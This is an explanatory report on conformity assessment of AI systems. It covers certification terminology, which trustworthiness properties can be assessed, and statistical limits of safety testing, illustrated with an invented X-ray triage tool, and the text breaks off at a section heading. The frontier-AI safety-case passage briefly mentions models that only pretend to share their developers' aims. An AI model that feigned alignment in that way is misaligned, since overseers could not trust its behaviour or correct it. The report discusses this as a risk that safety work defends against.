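# Conformity assessment of AI for safety, security, privacy and bias

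## What conformity assessment is and who carries it out

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that something meets stated requirements. It can apply to a smoke alarm, a welder, a hospital's record-keeping or a piece of software, and may involve a laboratory test, an inspector's visit, an audit or a combination of these. It usually ends in a document, such as a certificate, so that people who did not see the work can rely on the result. Regulators use conformity assessment to decide which products may go on sale, buyers use it to compare suppliers, and exporters use it to avoid repeating the same tests in every country.

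Conformity assessment developed around manufactured goods. Lawmakers and standards bodies now want to apply it to artificial intelligence, and the EU's AI Act provides for its use on systems the Act classes as high-risk. Whether a certificate for such a system deserves confidence depends first on what the certificate means. People use "certified", "accredited", "audited" and "tested" more or less interchangeably, but professionals mean something different by each.

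### Requirements, objects and schemes

The professional definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish as ISO/IEC 17000. They confirmed the text in September 2025, so it is current. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though the demonstration can also show that they are not.

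A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", for example in a law, a standard or a contract. An assessor cannot check a product against an expectation that nobody has stated, even if everybody shares it. Requirements can be as exact as a minimum loudness in decibels or as loose as "safe to use". The second example comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, a companion standard on schemes. The draft recommends writing requirements as outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where these apply, so that different assessors reach the same verdict on the same product.

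The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product, a process, a design, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation, or a combination of these. For a smoke alarm, the object could be an individual device, the design, the production line or the manufacturer's quality management. A positive result for one of these does not apply to the others.

A scheme is the set of rules that specifies the object to be assessed, the requirements it must meet and the method of assessment. It can fill volumes or be as simple as a purchase agreement between two companies, as in one example from the ISO/IEC draft. In that example, the supplier declares that its material meets the buyer's requirements, and an outside body certifies the supplier's quality management system. Every assessment has a scheme in this sense, even if it is unwritten, because the assessor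 must know what to assess, against which requirements, and how.

### From a test result to a statement of conformity

An assessment begins with selection, in which somebody plans the work and chooses the samples. The next step, determination, is to gather evidence. Someone then reviews whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, they issue a statement of conformity. Issuing the statement is called attestation. The statement can be a certificate, a mark on the product, a letter or an entry in a database.

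The evidence can come from several activities, including testing, inspection and auditing. Testing follows a set procedure to determine the value of a characteristic, such as how loud the alarm is at three metres. In an inspection, an inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms. Where the requirements are general, the inspector also relies on professional judgement, for example to decide whether the alarms in a block of flats hang in sensible places. In an audit, an auditor collects and weighs information to judge how far the requirements are met. Audits often cover processes and management systems, such as the way a factory deals with faulty batches.

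Validation and verification are the two terms that cause the most confusion. In conformity assessment, validation usually means confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible, for instance that a battery will last ten years in an ordinary home. Verification usually means confirming that a claim about the past is true, for instance that a factory cut its emissions last year. AI engineers use the same two words for a stage in building a system. *Information technology* (2024), an ISO/IEC working draft on assessment schemes for AI systems, warns that this will mislead readers unless the text says which sense it intends.

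A test report concerns only the items tested, but a statement of conformity can cover the whole object, including items that nobody has tested. The body that issues the statement takes responsibility for the inference from the tested items to the rest. For this reason, ISO/IEC treat the decision, rather than the test, as the defining activity of conformity assessment.

How far the inference extends depends on the scheme. In the simplest type of product certification in the draft, the certification body examines one or more samples and certifies the product type, but its attestation does not cover units the factory makes afterwards. In a more demanding type, the body also keeps taking samples from the factory or from shops, and assesses the production process or audits the management system. This repeated assessment, which keeps a statement valid after it is issued, is called surveillance.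 If the object stops meeting the requirements, the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement.

### First, second and third parties

Any of these activities can be carried out by one of three kinds of party. A first party provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object. A second party, such as a purchaser, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

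A consultant whom a manufacturer hires and controls carries out first-party work, even if the two firms are formally separate. Consumer organisations count as second parties, and ISO/IEC also class regulators as second parties when they apply consumer-protection law, because they represent users' interests. If software does all the testing, the draft on schemes attributes the work to the people or organisations that made the tool or are responsible for its use, so automation does not create a fourth kind of party.

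The names of the statements follow from the parties:

- A **declaration** is an attestation by the first party. The manufacturer itself states that its alarm meets the standard.
- **Certification** is an attestation by a third party about a product, process, management system, person or other object.
- **Accreditation** is also an attestation by a third party, but its object is an assessment body. It formally confirms that the body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific assessment activities.

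Second-party attestation has no name of its own.

One party can gather the evidence and another can sign the statement of conformity. A manufacturer can have an independent laboratory test its alarm, then issue its own declaration based on the results. "Independently tested" is therefore a weaker claim than "certified", because no independent body has decided that the whole product conforms. Conversely, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that testing by a buyer may in some circumstances serve as a basis for third-party certification.

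Third-party assessment costs money and takes time, so it is not the default. ANSI considers third-party testing appropriate, for example, when the market demands it, when the risks of non-compliance are high, or when the provider wants to give users more confidence than its own claims would.

### The chain behind a smoke alarm

A manufacturer that wants a certificate for a new smoke alarm applies to a certification body, which in Britain might be BSI, the British Standards Institution. According to BSI's *Smoke alarms*, a guide for manufacturers, the assessors first need a full description of the product in the terminology of the relevant standard: whether it runs on mains power, what kind of sensor it has, and whether it links to other alarms. This description defines the object of the assessment, and the requirements come from EN 14604, the European standard for smoke alarms. If the evidence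 satisfies the reviewers, BSI issues a certificate and lists it publicly. One entry in BSI's *Check company, site and product certificates* gives a number, the scope "Domestic Smoke Alarms", the standard BS EN 14604, a start date of 22 January 2025 and an expiry date of 11 June 2027.

One reason to believe BSI is that another organisation, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), has examined it. UKAS accredits certification bodies; FPA's *Term time*, an article from Britain's Fire Protection Association, says it "checks the checkers". Its assessors apply the international standard ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 to those that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17024 to those that certify people. According to European Accreditation, the regional association of accreditation bodies, such an examination covers the skills and experience of the staff,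 the body's independence from its clients, and its handling of conflicts of interest.

UKAS is in turn evaluated by other accreditation bodies, and UKAS (2022) places this peer evaluation above itself at the top of its diagram. Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011 and on that basis recognise one another's accreditations. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation has run the worldwide arrangement, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The highest level of checking is therefore done by peers, with some public authority behind them. In the EU each accreditation body is a national one, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024),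 a technical report from the European standards organisations, calls accreditation "the last level of public control in the conformity assessment system".

That report sorts the rules along the chain into five levels, which show who has to follow which rules. Level 1 holds the rules for accreditation bodies. Level 2 holds the kinds of activity for which a body can seek accreditation, such as testing or product certification. Level 3 holds the general standard for each kind of certification, and level 4 adds rules for a particular field, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems. Level 5 holds all the requirements on the object itself, which are the only ones a manufacturer has to meet.

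At level 3, CEN-CENELEC prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. The same standard governs product certification in fire safety, so the process for certifying an AI system is mostly the same as for a smoke alarm. The new and difficult parts are at levels 4 and 5.

A body can also issue certificates without being accredited, because the definition of certification requires only that the certifier be a third party. The ISO/IEC draft on AI schemes lists three ways a product certification body might show its competence: accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess one another, or a declaration by the body itself. With a declaration, the reader of the certificate has only the certifier's word that it is competent, so it helps to check which of the three applies.

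### What a certificate does not do

According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys an assurance that the requirements have been met, but this assurance does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". A contract or statute may attach legal consequences to a certificate, as EU product law does, but the legal force then comes from the contract or statute.

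The second limit, which matters more in practice, is that a certificate covers only the stated requirements. A smoke alarm's certificate can be correct even if the alarm is ugly, overpriced or easy to hack through its wireless link, as long as the standard contains no requirement on those points. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore has to know which requirements it refers to, in which edition, and for which object and use. A logo on a web page conveys almost none of this. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that a certificate for an AI system should state all of it, along with the intended users, any uses for which the system is not intended, the dates of issue and expiry, and the accreditation status of the assessors.

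### An invented example: a tool for emergency X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI program that analyzes chest X-rays as they arrive from the emergency department. When it detects a possible collapsed lung, it moves the scan to the top of the queue so that a radiologist sees it sooner. It does not make a diagnosis. If it misses a collapsed lung, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and each false alarm pushes other patients' scans further back.

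In this invented case, the company trained the tool on 200,000 scans and tested it on 10,000 others, of which 500 show a collapsed lung. Of those 500 patients, 400 are in group A and 100 are in group B.

| Scans in the invented test | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, group A | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Collapsed lung, group B | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 570 | 8,930 | 9,500 |
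| All scans | 1,040 | 8,960 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 470 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 94%, and misses 30. It raises false alarms on 570 of the 9,500 other scans, or 6%. Because collapsed lungs are rare, only 470 of the 1,040 flags, about 45%, are correct. The tool finds 95% of the collapsed lungs in group A and 90% of those in group B.

Whether the invented tool conforms depends on the stated requirement. If the requirement is to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs, the tool passes. If it must also keep false alarms to 5% of the scans without a collapsed lung, it fails. If it must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs in each group, it fails because it falls short in group B, although it meets the threshold in group A. All three verdicts rest on the same test. A certificate for the first requirement alone would be accurate, but a hospital could not learn from it whether the tool meets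 the other two.

The object of assessment is also open. It could be the program, the program together with the queue and the radiologists who use it, or the company's process for developing and updating it. The company could declare conformity based on its own test, a hospital could try the tool on its own scans as a second party, and a certification body could assess it as a third party. This report will use the same invented tool and numbers as the test case for safety, security, privacy and bias in turn.

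## Which trustworthiness properties can be assessed

An assessor can determine by counting whether the hypothetical X-ray tool finds 90% of collapsed lungs. Buyers and lawmakers also want AI to be fair, secure, explainable or truthful, and they usually call AI with all these properties "trustworthy". Some of these properties do not fit into an assessment scheme, and others fit only after someone replaces them with a narrower property.

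### Trust and trustworthiness

The ISO/IEC vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people and organisations that affect a system or are affected by it. For the invented X-ray tool, they include patients, radiologists, the hospital and the company that sells the tool.

Trust is an attitude, which ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) defines as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a system will behave as intended. A survey can measure that confidence, but the answers describe the people surveyed rather than the system. The invented tool misses 30 of 500 collapsed lungs whether the radiologists believe it catches every one or lose faith in it after a bad week. Trust is warranted when the system has the property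 that people trust it for.

The words "in a verifiable way" make assessment part of the definition, so a system that met everybody's expectations but that nobody could check would not be trustworthy. The definition does not specify which expectations to check, because the relevant characteristics vary with the sector, product, data and technology. Several organisations have tried to fill that gap with lists of characteristics.

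### Three lists of properties

The longest list is in the ISO/IEC working draft of June 2024 on assessment schemes for AI systems, which later received the number ISO/IEC 42007. It has 25 entries, in alphabetical order. Sorted by subject, they are:

- **Doing the task:** accuracy, truthfulness, quality and suitability.
- **Continuing to do it:** reliability, robustness, resilience, availability, predictability and maintainability.
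- **Avoiding harm:** safety, security, privacy, and bias and fairness.
- **Letting people check and steer:** transparency, explainability, traceability, verifiability and controllability.
- **Fitting in with users and other technology:** usability, compatibility, interoperability, portability and efficient use of resources.
- **The whole:** trustworthiness itself.

Two shorter lists are better known. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, named seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. An expert group set up by the European Commission named seven requirements in 2019, and the EU's AI Act refers to them.

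| Subject | ISO/IEC draft | NIST framework | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security | Security | Secure and resilient | Part of technical robustness and safety |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Bias | Bias and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
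| Performance | Accuracy, reliability and others | Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety |
| Openness | Transparency, explainability, traceability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Transparency |
| Accountability | No entry | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Controllability | No entry | Human agency and oversight |
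| Society and environment | Efficient use of resources | No entry | Societal and environmental well-being |

Safety, security, privacy and bias appear in all three, but so do performance and openness. The four probably stand apart because each concerns a distinct kind of harm to people: injury, attack, exposure of their private lives, or worse treatment than others receive. Assessors also had standards for most of them before AI became a concern. The working draft's bibliography includes IEC 61508 on the safety of electronic systems, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 27701 on privacy. Bias is the newest of the four. The 2020 ISO/IEC overview gave twelve examples of trustworthiness characteristics, and fairness was not among them.

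The number of properties on a list means little, because some organisations list separately what others group under a broader property. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ISO/IEC definition and arrives at eight dimensions, with privacy and security both included in safety. A company could therefore pass on "safety" under one scheme and fail under another without changing its product.

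The same term can have several meanings. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online comparison of ISO definitions, lists three for "autonomy". The first requires that a system can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention, the second that it can work for long periods without people, and the third that it follows rules it has learned for itself. A simple factory robot that runs all night meets only the second. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) found that existing attempts to formalise trustworthy AI do not define "transparency" unambiguously. They expect developers to struggle to turn the AI Act into technical decisions, as programmers did with the principles of EU data protection law.

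### The dispute over the list, and the state of the standard

Some early readers of the working draft objected to the length of the ISO/IEC list, saying that evaluating a system against every property would be "near impossible and take forever". Others wanted to keep only properties from ISO/IEC's existing documents on AI concepts and trustworthiness, and still others wanted to drop the trustworthiness vocabulary altogether.

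The drafters answered that the owner of a scheme would choose a combination of properties from the list, probably a small one at first, and that the list would ensure that different schemes used the same names for the same things. This is a fair answer to the complaint about time, but the drafters had not yet done the hard part. A table in an annex has a row for each of the 25 properties, but the columns for description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards are all blank.

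ANSI proposed the standard in June 2024, and the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC registered the project that November. The text has since become a draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), dated August 2026. A public enquiry in Germany closed on 3 November. Susanne Kuch, an employee of the German accreditation body DAkkS, manages the project. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

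The published standard may differ considerably from the 2024 draft. The August version has 24 pages and the 2024 draft had 38, although about a quarter of the draft was bibliography and much of the rest was notes to the drafters. The drafters expected the list of properties to shrink and left open replacing it with another way of describing what assessors should check. The draft's test for keeping a property on the list should therefore stay useful for longer than the list itself.

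### A test of assessability

The drafters wrote that any property kept on the list will eventually need a "measurable and assessable" description, so that a scheme can state the property as a specified requirement. If nobody can write such a description, conformity assessment of that property is impossible.

Read literally, the second half of this test excludes almost nothing, because even "the system shall be trustworthy" would count as a specified requirement. The demand for something measurable and assessable is what gives the test its force, and it comes down to four conditions:

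1. **A defined object.** The assessor must know where the system begins and ends. This is harder for AI than for a smoke alarm, because an AI system may adapt, depend on particular data or form one part of a larger product. A proposal for a further standard, ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, would set minimum contents for such a description, because ISO/IEC 42007 does not.
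2. **A measure.** This is what the assessor records. It can be a number, or a yes or no.
3. **A threshold.** The requirement must say which results pass.
4. **A repeatable method.** A second competent assessor who follows the same procedure should reach the same verdict.

A requirement can partly meet the four conditions. For example, inspectors have no exact measure for whether smoke alarms are in sensible places, but two experienced inspectors will mostly agree. The further a requirement falls short of the conditions, the more certification depends on who does the assessment.

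### Accuracy, an easy case

Accuracy is how close a system's results are to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. For the invented X-ray tool, the object of assessment could be one version of the program, and the accepted values could come from a panel of radiologists. The tool correctly sorts 470 scans with a collapsed lung and 8,930 without one. That is 9,400 of the 10,000 scans, so its accuracy is 94%.

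Even here, overall accuracy can be a badly misleading measure. A program that never flags anything would be right about all 9,500 scans without a collapsed lung, so it would score 95%, higher than the tool, while missing every collapsed lung. A sensible scheme would set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms.

The threshold needs the same care. Raza and colleagues convert many different test scores into five bands, and by default a rate of 80% or more falls in the top band, "excellent". Their framework is meant for language models, agents and systems that combine text with images or sound. The default would rate the invented tool "excellent" even if it missed 100 of 500 collapsed lungs. However, Raza and colleagues allow revised thresholds and extra tests for particular uses.

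A requirement should also specify how to account for chance variation in test results. The tool found 94% of the collapsed lungs in its test, but with 500 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 96%. If the requirement is 93%, the tool passes on the observed rate but fails if the whole interval must lie above 93%. Both rules are reasonable, so the scheme owner has to choose one before the test.

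### Explainability, a middling case

An explainable system can present the main factors behind its results in a way that people understand. Suppose the invented tool outlines the region of the scan that led to each flag. A scheme could turn this into several requirements:

- Every flag comes with an outline. An assessor can check this in minutes, but the outline might be in the wrong place.
- The outline covers the collapsed lung, as radiologists have marked it, in at least 90% of the correct flags. With 470 correct flags, the tool would have to manage this on 423.
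- When the assessor masks the outlined region, the flag usually disappears. This checks whether the region really influenced the program.
- Radiologists who see the outlines reject more of the false alarms than radiologists who do not. This needs an experiment with people, and its result may depend on how experienced they are.

Each requirement can satisfy the four conditions, but a tool could meet any one requirement while failing the others. A certificate for "explainability" would therefore mean little unless it specified which requirement the tool met.

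According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, measuring a simpler concept tends to give more consistent results, but evaluators learn less about the system and may no longer be measuring what they set out to measure.

### Truthfulness and trustworthiness, the hard cases

Truthfulness hardly applies to the hypothetical X-ray tool, which sorts scans without stating anything in words. It is difficult to assess in systems such as chatbots, because people can ask them about anything. An assessor can sample scans from a hospital's emergency department, but no comparable collection exists of all the questions a chatbot may have to answer. In some fields experts disagree about the right answer, and in others it changes from month to month. "Truthful" can also mean either that a system's statements are correct or that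 it does not mislead. These properties are separate, because a system can be mistaken without being deceptive, or mislead with true statements.

In practice, evaluators use a substitute. For factuality, Raza and colleagues choose TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its clear measure and published method would suit a requirement, but it covers only those questions. Its scoring also treats "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Raza and colleagues also point out that the same model can score differently depending on whether the evaluator checks which of several answers it rates as most probable or reads what it writes.

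A narrower requirement can meet all four conditions. For instance, a scheme could require a chatbot for pharmacists to agree with the official leaflet in at least 98% of answers to questions about dosage, with a limit on refusals. "Accuracy about dosage" would be a more honest name for this property than "truthfulness", since the result doesn't measure whether the chatbot is truthful on other subjects.

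Trustworthiness is harder to assess, despite being on the list. By definition it concerns stakeholders' expectations, which can conflict. A patient with a collapsed lung wants the invented tool to flag every doubtful scan, but each false alarm delays care for a patient with another urgent condition. Somebody has to decide how much each expectation counts before an assessor can measure trustworthiness. There is also no threshold, because ISO/IEC's overview leaves levels of trustworthiness outside its scope. For similar reasons, Raza and colleagues report eight separate results and provide no standard weights for combining them.

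A scheme could define "trustworthy" as meeting a set of other requirements, such as those on safety, security, privacy and bias. The word would then add nothing to those requirements, and readers might take it to cover more than they do. By the drafters' own test, trustworthiness should be removed from the list.

### Properties that serve as evidence

The list also mixes properties that people want for their own sake, such as safety and privacy, with properties that help someone check the others, such as traceability. If the invented tool logs each scan, its result and the software version, the hospital can find out after a missed case whether a recent update caused the error. However, a tool with perfect records could still miss half of the collapsed lungs.

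Robustness and reliability describe how well a system maintains some other property. A requirement that an X-ray tool be "robust" is incomplete until it specifies what must stay constant and under which changes, for example that the tool still finds 90% of collapsed lungs after the hospital replaces its scanner.

Transparency can matter both for its own sake and as evidence about other properties. Patients may reasonably feel entitled to know that software ranks their scans, even if the knowledge changes nothing, while a technical file on the training data is mainly evidence for assessors. Calibration is one measurable part of transparency, and Raza and colleagues use it as such. It compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. Suppose the invented tool attaches "90% sure" to 500 of its 1,040 flags and is right on 400 of them, or 80%. It attaches "20% sure" to the other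 540 and is right on 70, or 13%. The gaps are 10 and 7 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of flags, is about 8.5 points. An assessor could compare this average with a limit.

A scheme should include requirements for documents and logs, because without them an assessor may be unable to verify anything else. However, these cannot replace requirements on safety or bias. A scheme owner who is free to choose the requirements may be tempted to rely mostly on documents and logs, because they are easier to check than outcomes.

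### Requirements that are hard to measure

According to NIST's 2025 outline, evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria, and testing may never fully settle heavily debated matters such as ethical behaviour. Evaluators can choose how to assess other abstract goals. For example, they can split user satisfaction into small measures that a program records automatically, or survey users about their overall satisfaction. The survey measures satisfaction more directly, but it may cost more and give less precise and consistent results.

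A requirement can also be easy to measure but wrong for its purpose. NIST's example is an organisation that wants a secure AI system but tests only the model, not the infrastructure around it. Even a flawless test of the model may show little about the system's security. For the invented X-ray tool, such a test would leave out the hospital server that holds the queue.

By August 2026 NIST had gone further towards tailored test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own objectives. The organisation chooses test events and tools that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomes that there is no standard list of tests every system must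 pass. In his career in technology risk, he has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

That flexibility suits a hospital that wants to try the invented tool on its own scans. It suits certification less well, because a certificate is useful for comparing suppliers only if they all met the same requirements. But fixed requirements can turn a measure into a target, and it can then stop being a good measure. The NIST draft discusses this problem as Goodhart's law. If every supplier knows that the pass mark is 90% on a particular set of scans, some will build tools that do well on those scans and worse in the emergency department.

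## Safety

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a system can count as safe even if it occasionally hurts someone. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies these terms, long used in aviation and nuclear power, to advanced AI. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, the hazard is a queue in the wrong order, and the hazardous event is a patient with a collapsed lung waiting too long.

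No measurement can determine which risks are unacceptable. Suppose that waiting seriously harms one in 50 of the patients whose collapsed lung the invented tool misses. The tool misses 6%, so about 1 in 830 patients with a collapsed lung is seriously harmed. That may be much better than having no tool, when all 500 scans would have kept their ordinary place in the queue, but it may also be worse than a rival tool achieves. According to Feakins and colleagues, regulators, users and developers have to decide how much risk they will tolerate. British safety regulation often asks for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the responsible party may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

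### Reliable but unsafe, and unsafe without an attacker

A reliable system consistently does what its designers intended, but it can still be unsafe. If the company had designed the hypothetical tool to look only for large collapses, the tool could find every one and still leave patients with small but growing collapses in the queue. A tool that crashes twice a week is unreliable, but it may do no harm if staff get a warning and the queue returns to order of arrival.

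Security concerns deliberate attacks, and none of the tool's 30 misses required one. Security and safety still affect each other, since an intruder who reorders the queue endangers patients. For that reason, the scope BSI gives for a planned specification on AI and functional safety includes the effect of security threats on safety.

*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX. The scheme treats reliability, cybersecurity and safety separately, with 36 objectives for reliability, five for cybersecurity and only two for safety. However, it also includes a risk analysis, and many of its 62 objectives on human oversight presumably bear on safety too.

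### What a test can prove

The hypothetical tool missed 30 of 500 collapsed lungs, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 4.1% to 8.5%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

If the limit is 10%, the tool meets it, because the whole interval lies below 10%. If the limit is 5%, the results do not show whether the tool meets it, because they fit a true rate of 4.5% but also rates above 5%. Both conclusions assume that the test patients resemble the hospital's own. The average also does not show how the rate differs between groups of patients.

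Now suppose the company builds a far better version that misses nothing in its test. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the scans are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* scans without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 scans without a miss, the company can claim a miss rate below 3/500, or 0.6%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 scans without a miss.

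All 30,000 scans must show a collapsed lung. Only 5% of the scans in the invented test did, so the company would have to collect about 600,000 emergency scans. A hospital that takes 100 a day would need more than 16 years. If the tool missed one collapsed lung, the number required would rise from 30,000 to about 47,400. Even a tool with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, would have about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 scans.

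### Why testing alone fails for rare catastrophes

Testing would take impractically long to show that a machine rarely causes disasters. To show a rate below one disaster in a billion hours, its maker would have to run it for three billion hours without one. That would take a single machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel about 340 years. For some harms that worry AI researchers, such as an AI system helping somebody build a biological weapon, nobody could run the full trial even once.

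Testers can use far fewer test cases if they seek out difficult ones. If one scan in 1,000 shows a collapsed lung behind a metal implant, and the tool fails on fewer than 10% of these scans, they add less than 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure rate. By the rule of three, 30 such scans without a failure are enough to show that the tool fails on fewer than 10% of them. This method works only for difficulties that somebody has thought of, and only if the estimate of how common they are is right.

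Learned models make unknown difficulties more likely. ISO and IEC explain why in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The quality of a learned model is limited by the examples it is trained on. As common cases accumulate, training fits the model more closely to them and less closely to rare but real ones, so it can fail to account for extreme conditions that matter greatly for safety. A test set collected the same way as the training data will probably lack the same cases.

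### Controlling how a system is built

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. Their main answer is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective function working when needed, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical reactor. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. Developers assess the risk, work out how much the function must reduce it, and choose the level accordingly. A function that is seldom needed must fail in fewer than 1 in 10 demands at level 1, and in fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

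Developers reach level 4 without running 30,000 trials. They calculate hardware failure rates from component data, and for software they follow methods of specification, design, review and testing that become stricter at each level. A strict process makes dangerous faults less likely but does not directly measure how many remain. Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about integrity levels but think similar standards could help developers of advanced AI.

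Functional safety relies on knowing what the software should do and why it does it. Developers can usually show both for a function that follows a known physical law. But people often turn to machine learning because no scientific model of the task exists. For example, no programmer could specify exactly which pixels in an image show a collapsed lung. In such cases, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes compatibility with functional-safety requirements as "hard to demonstrate".

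The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which is still in development, is meant to add requirements for AI to the existing functional-safety standards. DIN, the German standards institute, lists part 1, on requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. Part 2 will give guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which connects AI development to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard.

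Among the arrangements within the scope of TS 22440, using a conventional safety function to guard an AI system looks especially useful. The hospital could add a simple timer that alerts a radiologist to any scan that has waited an hour, regardless of the invented tool's output. Engineers can specify and check a timer by ordinary methods. Even if the tool failed completely, the timer would limit how long a scan went unnoticed, provided a radiologist was free to respond. Not every AI system has such a simple safeguard. For example, no program as simple as a timer can tell whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

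### Arguing from the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues trace their spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for road tests, so the developer has to explain why its evidence is enough.

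A short safety case for the invented tool might claim that it is acceptably safe for ranking emergency chest X-rays at one hospital, and support this with narrower claims:

- A radiologist receives an alert about every scan that has waited an hour. The evidence is a set of tests on the timer.
- The tool misses fewer than 10% of collapsed lungs. The evidence is the test on 500 cases, together with a comparison between those patients and the hospital's own.
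- Radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as they did before. The company has no evidence for this.

A test report would not have revealed the missing evidence, because nobody had planned a test of the radiologists.

Safety cases have recently become popular among developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share them, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledged that it is hard to make them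 as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for frontier AI but think much of the work so far rests on a misunderstanding of them. In their reading, this work mostly consists of arguments that a model is safe to release because evaluators found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. In their example,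 the top claim is that a frontier model does not lead to a catastrophe. They support it with separate arguments about weapons of mass destruction and about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Each argument covers development, deployment and the time afterwards.

Another criticism is that a developer who sets out to argue for safety will find reasons to believe in it. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers build a proper safety case as part of risk management, gathering evidence throughout. This describes a good safety case well, but it does not help an outsider judge whether a particular one meets that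 standard.

An assessor can easily check that a safety case exists, names the hazards and cites evidence for each claim. Whether the argument is convincing is a matter of judgement, and two competent assessors may disagree, particularly about frontier AI, where there is little experience to draw on. A certificate based only on the easy checks would be repeatable, but it would provide almost no evidence that the system is safe.

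### Measuring outcomes in use

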